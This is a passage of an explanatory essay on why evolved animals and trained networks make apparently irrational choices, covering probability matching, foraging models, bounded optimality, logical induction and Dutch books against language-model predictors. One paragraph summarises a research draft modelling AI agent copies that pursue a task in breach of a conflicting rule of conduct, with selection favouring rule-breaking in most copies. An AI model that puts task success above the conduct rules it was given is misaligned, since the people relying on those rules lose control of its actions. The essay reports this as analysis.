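| 90% | 56% | 7,203,495 | 110% |
| 100% | extinct at first rain | 0 | 125% |

In the simulation, the lineage that always chose the valley was far ahead after 13 generations, with almost 16 million members, but rain in the fourteenth wiped it out. It was unlikely to last much longer, because the chance of 25 sunny generations in a row is only about 1 in 1,300. Likewise, the gamblers who staked everything on each bet went broke because a single loss took all they had.

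Choosing at random in these proportions looks irrational in an individual, because the independence axiom implies that a lottery between two options can't be better than the better of the two. Yet people often do something similar when they guess the outcomes of a biased coin. They call heads about as often as it comes up, although they would be right more often if they always called the likelier side. Brennan and Lo note that researchers have found this behaviour, known as "probability matching", in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates too. Shared risk is one possible origin, though limited memory or attention could also produce it.

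The model produces exact matching only under fairly extreme conditions. If a nest in the wrong place still produced one chick instead of none, the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the valley, even with shared weather. With outcomes between these extremes, the best strategy is often to randomise, but not in proportion to the probabilities. The theory therefore explains why selection might favour some randomness, but it explains less well why so many species would match probabilities closely.

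*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026, draft from November) applies the model to AI agents. In each generation of a lineage, all copies face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Only copies that took the rewarded action are copied again, and the rest disappear. Copies that always pursue the task succeed 80% of the time, but their whole lineage ends the first time the environment rewards good conduct. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

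For any other division, with a share f pursuing the task, growth falls by 0.8 ln(0.8/f) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − f)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At f = 0.95 it is about 0.14, which makes each generation about 13% smaller than it could have been. When the environment never rewards the task action, it is best for no copies to take it.

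The model would apply if a company withdrew every copy of an agent after one kind of failure. It seems to describe ordinary reinforcement learning poorly, because the training algorithm adds up rewards over many separate attempts. This is closer to the case where each bird has its own weather, and it pushes an agent towards always taking whichever action is rewarded more often. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in settings based on their theory, but they say these experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models.

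The nesting formula applies directly to learning to predict text. The usual training score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next. If one word follows a phrase 75% of the time and another 25%, the model scores best by giving them those probabilities. A model that picks words at random from its predictions will match probabilities, even when a user wants the likelier answer every time.

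### Optimism, pessimism and risk

Animals can also seem to hold beliefs that are too hopeful or too gloomy. Fawcett and colleagues discuss an animal that must survive for some number of days before it can breed, and can't tell how many predators are about. Suppose half of all seasons have few predators and half have many. A bold animal survives each day with probability 99% in a good season and 80% in a bad one. A cautious animal eats less, and its daily chances of survival are 98% and 90% respectively.

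Caution gives the better chance of surviving a single day, 94% against 89.5% when averaged over the two kinds of season. But if the animal has to survive 50 days and the number of predators stays the same throughout, boldness gives the better chance. Almost no animal survives a bad season, bold or cautious. In a good season, 61% of bold animals survive but only 36% of cautious ones, so the overall chances are about 30% and 18%. The animal should therefore behave as if predators were scarce, because its behaviour hardly matters when they are common. If the number of predators changed at random every day, caution would be better over the 50 days too.

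The bold animal need not believe anything false. It could know that half of all seasons are bad and still choose boldness because it cares about surviving all 50 days. An observer who assumes it cares about surviving today will wrongly conclude that it underestimates the danger. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, similarly distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not.

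Selection can favour pessimism in other conditions. Fawcett and colleagues describe a population spread over many patches of habitat, each of which may be good or bad in any generation. If few offspring move between patches, a bad generation can wipe out a whole lineage, so selection favours acting as if conditions were poor. If more offspring move, the lineage is spread over many patches and can survive some losses. If good patches also tend to stay good, a lineage whose members gamble on finding one can multiply there for several generations, which favours optimism.

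*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) describes a simulation that seems at first to show that selection favours a taste for risk. Simulated agents chose between pairs of gambles, each with a reward of 10 to 100 and a known probability. The agents differed in their attitude to risk, how they distorted probabilities, and how randomly they chose. Over 100 generations, they reproduced according to the rewards their type earned. The researchers repeated this in 10,000 environments.

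When 15 types of agent competed, undistorted risk-neutral agents, which valued gambles at their average reward, did best if choices were fairly precise. Risk-seeking agents did best if choices were very noisy. When Wu and Pulcu had 1,000 randomly generated types compete in each environment, the winners were mostly risk-seeking. They suggest that stronger competition favours risk-seeking, but the trend across population sizes was far from significant (p = 0.40).

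Wu and Pulcu attribute the risk-seeking agents' advantage to more reliable choices, and say it has little to do with liking risk. The agents computed a utility by raising the reward to some power, and chose more reliably when the utilities of two gambles were further apart. For example, a 50% chance of 80 and a 60% chance of 60 are worth 40 and 36 on average, a difference of 4. For a risk-seeking agent that raises rewards to the power 1.5, the difference in utility is about 79. At a noise level where the risk-neutral agent picks the better gamble 69% of the time, the risk-seeking agent picks it almost every time. It makes other mistakes, such as preferring a 35% chance of 100 to an 80% chance of 50, but it makes fewer mistakes because of noise. The advantage shrank when Wu and Pulcu made the risk-neutral agents' choices more precise.

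The agents' risk-seeking mostly compensated for a defect in how they chose. A taste for risk doesn't violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, although randomness and distorted probabilities do. The simulation shows that selection can favour one departure from the obvious ideal because it offsets another.

### Rules that misfire in the laboratory

In all these models, behaviour suits the environment in which it evolved. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) considers what happens when the environment changes. Selection acts on how a rule performs, and several rules may perform equally well in the wild but very differently in a laboratory, where some may do very badly. Their example is the debate over whether animals maximise their gains or follow the "matching law", dividing their effort among options in proportion to the rewards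 each has yielded. They add that researchers may misjudge what is optimal by analysing a setting that is too simple.

Honeybees seem to break a consistency rule called path independence, which requires an animal's decisions to depend on what it knows about the present, not on how things got there. Bees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only ever had 20%. But the rule may not suit life in nature, where past conditions help to predict how conditions will change, and a bee that has recently found something better may have good reason to look for it again. Fawcett and colleagues point out that the standard experiments remove any connection between past and future, so the bee responds to a pattern that the experiment has removed.

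In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave captive starlings a choice between two options. One gave food half the time, but the bird had to wait ten seconds to find out whether it would get any. The other gave food only 20% of the time, but a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. The bird still had to wait ten seconds, so it could do nothing with the information. The starlings chose the informative option 99.9% of the time and lost 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it even when it gave food only 10% of the time, which raised the loss to 80%.

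They understood the odds. When the researchers let them choose between the signals directly, they mostly preferred the signal for certain food to the signal for a 50% chance of food, and the 50% signal to the signal for no food. An agent that satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and cared only about food would also have preferred the option with the higher overall chance of food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by how predators hunt in the wild. A predator that sees its prey escape can give up the chase and look for something else. Suppose a full chase takes ten seconds and one kind of prey either escapes at once or gets caught. The predator then spends ten seconds chasing per catch, however often the prey escapes. If it had to complete every chase and caught half its prey, it would spend twenty seconds per catch. In the experiment the birds couldn't give up,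 but they chose as though they could. When the researchers delayed the signal until just before the outcome, the strong preference for the informative option disappeared, as this explanation predicts.

The explanation is weaker as a claim that the preference is optimal in nature, because this calculation leaves out the time spent searching for prey. If we include it, a predator should prefer the 20% option to the 50% option only if it finds new prey within about 3.3 seconds on average. For the 10% option, the limit is about 1.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the birds ignore search time when choosing between two foods in front of them. That may well be right, but it would mean the birds use a rough rule that sometimes gets them less food in the wild too.

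Starlings may seldom have to choose between two foods side by side. The ecologist Tanya Latty suggests in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that many animals evolved to meet foods one at a time, and to decide whether to eat each one or keep looking.

Experiments can also create inconsistencies by accident. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that some apparent violations come from differences in the animals' physical state. An animal has to learn about a poor option through experience, whereas a person can read a description of it. If the training leaves one group of animals hungrier than another, the two groups may choose differently for that reason alone.

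### How much of the inconsistency is real?

Animals often choose consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave male fruit flies a choice between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 possible pairings. They checked every set of three lines for cycles, in which males prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The proportion without a cycle was 0.95 in the first experiment, 0.95 in a repeat and 0.99 with an unrelated strain of males. If a coin toss settled each pairing, the proportion would be about 0.75. The ranking persisted when the males were blind or in the dark. The preferred lines also tended to produce more offspring, but this pattern appeared only when the researchers excluded one line that was unattractive but very fertile.

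Each male chose only once, so the ranking is the population's. Like the company board, a population can in principle have different preferences from its members. The females' willingness to mate also influenced the result. When Arbuthnott and colleagues corrected for it, the remaining preferences were still mostly transitive but were no longer associated with the number of offspring.

Other results are mixed. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violation of transitivity when mice chose between rewards of different sizes or probabilities. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* found that nematode worms preferred one odour to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. That study ruled out pooling worms with different rankings as the cause of the cycle.

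None of the findings of consistent choice contradicts the foraging models, which show only that optimal choices can be intransitive in certain conditions. The models give no reason to expect cycles when each option's value stays the same whatever else is available, and a female fly's fertility presumably doesn't depend on which other flies are in the tube.

The main objection to the models is that they don't actually violate the axioms. The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the forager's choices look intransitive only because there are really more than three options. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the same model, similarly argues that the other foods are relevant because they carry information. Fawcett and colleagues themselves say that the axioms apply to one-off choices, which may include choosing a single rule to follow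 for a whole lifetime.

The objection is correct about the bird with three foods. The bird chooses among plans, not foods. If we subtract what it could have found elsewhere in the same time, eating C and then A is worth 7 units, A alone 6, B 4, and C alone 1. It always picks the available plan with the highest value. Likewise, the property developer maximises her earnings over the year, the bird near the cat maximises its chance of survival, and the bold animal maximises its chance of lasting 50 days. The objection covers all these cases, and in each we can state the full options and the time horizon before seeing the choice.

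To cover the nesting animals, we also have to change the measure of success to an animal's expected share of the next generation. When 75% of the population nests in the valley and 25% on the plateau, a valley animal has three offspring in a sunny generation, which is 4/3 of the average of 2.25. A plateau animal has three in a rainy generation, which is four times the average of 0.75. Sunny generations occur three quarters of the time and rainy ones a quarter, so an animal's expected number of offspring relative to the average is 1 in either place. By this measure, each animal is indifferent between the two places, and an indifferent agent can randomise without violating any axiom. An animal that randomises still has fewer offspring on average than one that always chooses the valley.

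The starlings are harder to defend. We could call them consistent by saying that they value early news as well as food, but they still lost most of the food they could have had and gained nothing else in the experiment. Describing the options more fully can make behaviour consistent without making it successful. At best, it shows that the same rule would have succeeded somewhere else.

So far, there is even less support for the objection in the case of the worms. The study traces their cycle to the way odours affect one another inside single sensory neurons. This explains how the cycle happens, but doesn't show whether it ever helped a worm find food. To defend the cycle in the same way as the bird's, someone would have to show that one odour helps predict what the worm will find next.

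## What errors should we expect from an agent with limited computation?

The worm has only 302 neurons, so limited hardware might explain its cycle even if the cycle never helps it find food. The foraging models assumed that animals could follow the best plan, however complicated. Real animals and trained networks have limited time, memory and wiring, so even the best program they can run may make mistakes that a larger system would avoid. To work out which mistakes to expect, we need a standard of rationality that takes into account the time and memory that thinking takes.

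### From "good enough" to the best program

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, proposed that people and firms "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level, then stop. Suppose a tenant views flats one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and each viewing reduces her payoff by 0.02. If the current flat is worth a, one more viewing would improve on it by (1 − a)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when a = 0.8, so she should take the first flat worth at least 0.8. On average she will view five flats and get one worth 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting 0.1 for the viewings.

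Her choices depend on the order in which she views the flats. She takes a flat worth 0.85 if she sees it before one worth 0.95, so her choices will look inconsistent to an observer who knows only which flats were available. But she never takes a flat worth 0.5. Satisficing therefore predicts that an agent will sometimes choose an acceptable option over a better one, but never an unacceptable option over an acceptable one.

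*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, says that Simon's idea describes many real decision-makers but gives no general account of how a limited agent should behave. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design for granted. They did not consider, for example, whether the tenant might do better to read the advertisements first.

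They distinguish four notions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Since choosing takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent also chooses what to think about, and finds the best combination of computation and action. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. But choosing the best computation also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

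Bounded optimality, the notion they favour, avoids this regress by comparing whole programs. If L is the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the score that program l earns on that machine in environment E, a bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine. To add some numbers, suppose a glance at an envelope takes half a second and gives the right destination 90% of the time, while reading the full address takes two seconds and is right 99% of the time. If a letter arrives every second, a machine that always reads will miss every other letter and sort only 49.5% of the mail correctly, so glancing is better. If a letter arrives every two seconds, reading is better. The glancing machine may misread the same awkward handwriting every time, so the errors of a bounded-optimal program needn't be random.

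Limits on computation can even help agents. If two players can reason without limit and know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, they will betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman, which shows that players with limited memory can end up cooperating almost completely.

Bounded optimality is a suitable standard for natural selection and gradient descent, because they also evaluate whole systems. The learned system doesn't have to work out whether its shortcuts are worthwhile. But an optimiser tries only some of the possible programs, so bounded optimality is an upper limit on how well the resulting system will perform.

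The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned a similar idea into a method for explaining human errors, which they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher states the problem that a mental process solves, proposes which operations the mind can use and how much time and effort each takes, and works out which procedure best balances accuracy against time and effort. She then compares its predictions with what people do, and revises her assumptions if they don't match. For example, someone who estimates a number by adjusting a first guess in small steps should stop when the improvement from another step wouldn't justify the extra time and effort. His answer will be biased towards his first guess, and more so if he is in a hurry.

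### The price of departing from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012) give a formula for errors of this kind in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their agent starts with a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each action before the agent considers the current payoffs. It can move to another policy p, but incurs a penalty for the computation this takes. They assume that the penalty for settling on an option depends only on how probable the option was, that less probable options carry larger penalties, and that the penalties for successive steps add up. These assumptions imply a penalty of −(1/β) ln p₀(a) for action a, where a larger β means a smaller penalty for the same change. The penalty is about 2.3/β for an action with a default probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1/β for one with a default probability of 0.9.

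The agent chooses p to maximise expected utility minus the expected cost:

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the default. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't change the total, so U(a) − (1/β) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z,

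where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β = 0, the agent follows its default, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Take two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and let the better one have a default probability of only 0.1:

| β | Chance of choosing the better action | Utility minus cost | Utility minus cost if it always chose the better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
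| 1 | 23% | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

At β = 5, the agent still makes a mistake 6% of the time, because the penalty for the extra computation needed to eliminate these mistakes would be slightly larger than the resulting gain in utility.

Ortega and Braun argue that an agent doesn't have to solve this optimisation problem before acting, which would lead to the same regress that the metalevel agent faces. It can instead draw options at random, keeping the best one so far, until its resources run out. Its choices will then be much like those in the formula, with β corresponding to the number of draws. If our agent draws from its default, it finds the better action 10% of the time with one draw, 41% with five and 94% with 27.

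The model predicts random mistakes that lean towards the default and become rarer as the stakes rise. With a fixed default and a fixed β, it doesn't predict cycles, because each action has a single score, p₀(a) exp(βU(a)), and in any pair the agent more often picks the action with the higher score. Adding a third option also doesn't change the relative odds of the other two. Ortega and Braun point out that a new option might change the default or β itself, and they suggest that a β that varies with context might explain Allais's paradox. Allowing such changes lets the model fit more behaviour but makes it harder to refute.

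### Range adaptation

A limited system can also make systematic mistakes because of how it stores values. Suppose a neuron signals value by firing between 0 and 100 times a second, with random errors of about 5. If this range has to cover values from zero to €1, two options worth 2.5 and 7.5 cents differ by only 5 spikes, and the noise hides the difference. If the neuron rescales so that 100 spikes means 10 cents, they differ by 50. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* describes neurons in the retina adjusting to the surrounding light in this way, and *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* discusses rewards in the same terms. But rescaling can cause mistakes when options are compared across settings, because 100 spikes means €1 in one setting and 10 cents in another.

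*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in 60 people. Participants saw abstract symbols in four fixed pairs and learned by trial and error which symbol in each pair was better. One pair involved gains of €1, one gains of 10 cents, one losses of 10 cents and one losses of €1. In the gain pairs, one symbol paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the loss pairs, one symbol lost money 25% of the time and the other 75%. Participants then chose between every possible pairing of the symbols, without feedback.

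The better symbol from the 10-cent gain pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the €1 pair was worth 25 cents. Across all combinations, participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol 41% of the time. When the two appeared together, they tended to prefer the 7.5-cent symbol. They also chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average, the better of the small-loss pair, more often than one that earned 2.5 cents, the worse of the small-gain pair.

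The model that fitted best mixes two ways of recording an outcome. One uses the amount in euros. The other is relative, recording the better outcome of each pair as 1 and the worse as 0, so avoiding a 10-cent loss counts as much as winning €1. With equal weights, close to the average estimate, the learned value is (0.75 + 0.075)/2, or about 0.41, for the 7.5-cent symbol and (0.25 + 0.25)/2, or 0.25, for the 25-cent symbol. The 7.5-cent symbol has the higher learned value whenever the relative record has a weight above about 26%. Participants with a higher weight on the relative record learned the 10-cent pairs better but did worse in the final test.

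The same mistake could have another cause. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* considers a model in which people get an internal reward as well as the money. In one data set, participants chose between the better option from a losing pair and the worse option from a winning pair. They chose correctly only 40% of the time, and both this model and range adaptation accounted for the choices adequately.

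Language models can show a similar trade-off without having neurons with a limited firing range. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) tested four older models, including GPT-4, on five such tasks, with all past outcomes listed in the prompt. Adding explicit comparisons between the outcomes of each round raised average accuracy during learning from 75% to 82%, but lowered it in the final test from 77% to 73%. So valuing things relatively is not by itself evidence of a limited firing range.

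### Capacity and probability matching

More capacity doesn't always mean fewer errors. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) evolved neural networks with four or eight hidden nodes to predict the next digit of a repeating string of 0s and 1s. The strings were between 3 and 729 digits long, and two thirds of the digits were 1s. After 1,000 generations, Feher da Silva and Baldo shuffled the digits so there was no pattern left to learn.

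Networks with too little capacity to learn their string did better on the shuffled digits than networks with enough. Those with enough capacity had learned to predict their string almost perfectly. On the shuffled digits they still guessed 1 about two thirds of the time, so they were right about 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). Those with too little capacity had evolved to guess 1 almost every time. They kept doing this on the shuffled digits and were right about 67% of the time.

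Here, probability matching comes from looking for patterns, rather than from shared risks as in Brennan and Lo's model. Compared with always guessing 1, finding a pattern raises accuracy by 1/3, while looking for one that isn't there lowers it by 1/9. If an animal had to use one strategy everywhere, looking for patterns would be more accurate overall as long as more than a quarter of the sequences it met had patterns it could learn.

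Evolution could not favour more flexible networks, because the networks received no random sequences until the final test. Including some random sequences during evolution might have favoured networks that stopped searching when the search failed, though Feher da Silva and Baldo stress that it is hard to know when to stop. The comparison with real animals is also uncertain, because Feher da Silva and Baldo say that pigeons and fish tend to maximise, whereas Brennan and Lo list both among the animals that match.

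### Several odours, one pair of neurons

The worm's cycle has a more specific cause. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports worms' choices between 28 options, which were seven attractive chemicals at various strengths and a blank. Worms usually chose the option that attracted them more when each was tested alone. But at certain strengths they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

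Much of the cycle comes from one pair of neurons, AWA, which responds to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. When diacetyl surrounded the worms, AWA responded less to trimethylthiazole, and worms that would normally approach that odour moved away from it. A background of trimethylthiazole did not reduce their attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without the AWA receptor for diacetyl kept approaching trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was present. This one-sidedness matters because if each odour weakened the other equally, the worms' order of preference would stay the same.

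The same interference breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Worms preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one. Adding trimethylthiazole as a third option reversed this preference to about two to one in favour of diacetyl, although only about 10% of the worms chose trimethylthiazole.

Using one pair of neurons to detect several odours presumably saves wiring, and preference cycles may be a side effect of this sharing. Violations of transitivity were more common in sets made up only of odours, which share sensory neurons, than in sets that included a salt. The cycles may also do little harm, since only 3% of the 243 sets of three different chemicals with clear results formed a full cycle.

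### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Limited computation affects beliefs as well as choices. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from ordinary arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't done the calculation and gives 7 a 10% chance is incoherent whether or not the digit is a 7, yet 10% seems the sensible answer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect a bounded reasoner's probabilities to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

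*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book requirement to suit such a reasoner. It treats her probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If she gives the claim a 10% chance, anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. Each day a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and she revises her prices. A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. Roughly, it exploits her if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

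A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, although *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this exact bound isn't crucial. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, and prove that its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. Long before that, it learns patterns that an efficient program could otherwise exploit. For example, it learns to give about a 10% chance to each possible value of a distant digit of π, if no efficient program can predict those digits.

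The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee coherence on any given day. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1 but not both, and the reasoner prices the claim that it outputs 0 and the claim that it outputs 1 at 60 cents each. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and will pay out at most $1. If the reasoner makes a mistake of this size every day for a million days, the trader will make at least $200,000, but the criterion only rules out unlimited profits. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if we changed its prices on any finite number of days.

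We therefore can't use the theory to predict how incoherent a particular animal or network will be. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. ARCHES adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and doesn't estimate how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task.

### Choices that keep their promises

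A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from decisions instead. Their agent faces one choice after another, and each time it estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and "promises" a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

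- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known sum x, which varies from 0 to 1, and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is a 1 and nothing otherwise. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always earns exactly x, so the agent must eventually expect at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, following "take the bet and expect 0.49" earns more than 0.49 on average, so the agent must also come to expect at least 0.49, and by the same reasoning any figure below 0.5. Because the agent can't keep overestimating, it must actually earn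 the larger of x and 0.5 on average. To do that, it has to take the bet nearly every time x is below 0.5, and take x nearly every time x is above 0.5.

The same argument limits money pumps. If one option in each round guarantees some reward, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the guaranteed average. A collector who can always refuse to trade will therefore lose nothing to the dealer on average in the long run, though there is no limit on how badly she does before then. Her total loss may also keep growing, for example if she pays him £1 on her 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on for ever. After a million decisions she would have lost £7, which is less than a thousandth of a penny per decision.

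Agents like this can be built, whereas bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to find. However, these agents are guaranteed to behave well only in the limit, and they need slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they consider. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in some trivial cases, an agent that meets the conditions for every hypothesis computable within a given time bound can't itself run within that bound. So an agent can't protect itself in this way against every strategy as fast as itself. The researchers leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make the agent's beliefs coherent.

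Both theories suggest that a limited learner's incoherence should last longest when a question is new, or when finding the mistake takes more computation than the learner has, though neither theory describes evolution or gradient descent. The learner can correct mistakes that recur and that it has enough computation to detect.

### Can an invented cost excuse any error?

These models could make almost any mistake look sensible. Suppose an agent with β = 1 picks the worse of our two actions 99% of the time. Ortega and Braun's formula fits this exactly if we assume the better action had a default probability of 0.37%. More generally, if we set p₀(a) proportional to p(a) exp(−βU(a)), the formula reproduces any probabilities we observe, as long as none is zero. Shah made the same point about utility functions, which can also fit any behaviour if we choose them after seeing it.

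Researchers have to measure the costs separately from the mistakes they want to explain. For instance, they could find the agent's default policy by watching what it does when both actions are worth the same. If it picks the first action 10% of the time in that case, and 23% of the time when that action is worth 1 more than the other, then β = 1. The model then predicts that the agent will pick the first action 94% of the time when the difference is 5. If the agent does so only 60% of the time, the model is wrong, at least if the default and the cost are fixed.

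The evolved networks come closest to this standard, because Feher da Silva and Baldo set the number of nodes themselves and could see how behaviour changed with it. The evidence on range adaptation is weaker. Neurons have a limited firing range, but Bavard and colleagues estimated how much people rescaled rewards by using the same choices that rescaling was meant to explain. They also found more rescaling in people who better understood how the task was arranged, and they cite evidence that a heavy memory load reduces it. Rescaling may therefore make better use of a limited firing range but require more memory or attention, so anyone who explains rescaling by limited resources has to specify which resource is scarce.

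The worm experiments identify the neurons involved in the cycle, but they don't measure how much energy or growth worms would give up to have separate neurons. To show that avoiding the cycle would do worms more harm than good, researchers would have to compare that loss with the food worms lose through the cycle, measuring both by their effect on the number of offspring. If separate neurons required little energy or growth, the cycle might simply be a mistake that selection never corrected.

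## What mistakes does machine-learning training leave in place?

Uncorrected mistakes are easier to study in neural networks than in worms, because researchers can repeat the training with one thing changed. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, called the corpus. In post-training, developers turn this "base model" into an assistant. They first train it on examples of instructions and good answers ("instruction tuning"), and often then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A mistake can survive because the training score doesn't penalise it, because the model learns it from the data, or because training never finds anything better.

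### A perfect predictor can still be Dutch-booked

Pretraining uses a logarithmic score, and the best possible model under that score gives each word a probability equal to its true frequency in that context. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that even this perfect predictor can be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

Suppose half the writers in a corpus say that Ash Hill is higher than Birch Hill, and the other half say the reverse. The Ash Hill writers produce 60% of their texts in a formal style and 40% in a chatty one, and the Birch Hill writers do the opposite. A formal text then comes from an Ash Hill writer 60% of the time, so the perfect predictor gives "Ash Hill is higher" a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is chatty. If these probabilities are used as prices for a share that pays $1 if Ash Hill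 is higher, a trader can sell one share for 60 cents in the formal style and buy one for 40 cents in the chatty style. Whichever hill is higher, the two shares cancel out and the trader keeps 20 cents.

In general, if each group uses its favoured style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, Bayes' rule gives prices of (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the trader's sure profit is ρ. Here ρ is 0.2. (Elsewhere in the paper Dragonevskiy limits a trader to one share in total, which would halve the profit.)

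A larger network or more text would only estimate the 60% and the 40% more precisely. Within either style the predictor is coherent, because its probabilities for the claim and its negation add up to 1. It is inconsistent only between styles, and the training score never compares a model's answers to the same question in two styles. Consistency would even worsen the score, since a model that answered 50% in both styles would have an average loss of 0.693 on these claims, against 0.673 for the inconsistent one.

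The size of the profit depends on the assumptions. Dragonevskiy assumes that there are two equally common types of writer, that each type is consistent but disagrees with the other, and that style partly reveals a writer's type. If nine writers in ten favoured Ash Hill, the prices would be about 93% and 86%, and the profit would fall to 7 cents. If style revealed nothing about the writer, there would be no profit. The paper has had no external peer review, but this theorem follows from Bayes' rule alone and is easy to check by hand.

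Dragonevskiy also assumes that the question is the same in both styles. One could object that the predictor's task is to say how a text continues, and formal texts do favour Ash Hill more often, so 60% and 40% are correct answers to different questions. The foraging bird's cycle disappears in the same way once we describe its options fully. Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly. But a user is free to choose the style, and that choice carries no information about the hills, so someone who only wants to know which hill is higher gets a different answer depending on the style. He therefore attributes the defect to a mismatch between imitating authors, which pretraining rewards, and answering questions, which an assistant has to do.

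This seems right, but it limits what the theorem proves. We can't treat a perfect predictor's outputs as its beliefs about hills, because the network might contain a single consistent estimate of their heights and separately predict what each kind of author would say. Post-training could draw on such an estimate, or directly penalise differences between the answers given in different styles, as Dragonevskiy later does, but pretraining alone does not reward the model for making its answers agree.

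### Where models get human biases

Human writing contains systematic errors as well as disagreements. For example, people tend to prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent, and language models often do the same. Researchers had suspected that instruction tuning was the cause, because earlier experiments found stronger biases in tuned models than in their base models.

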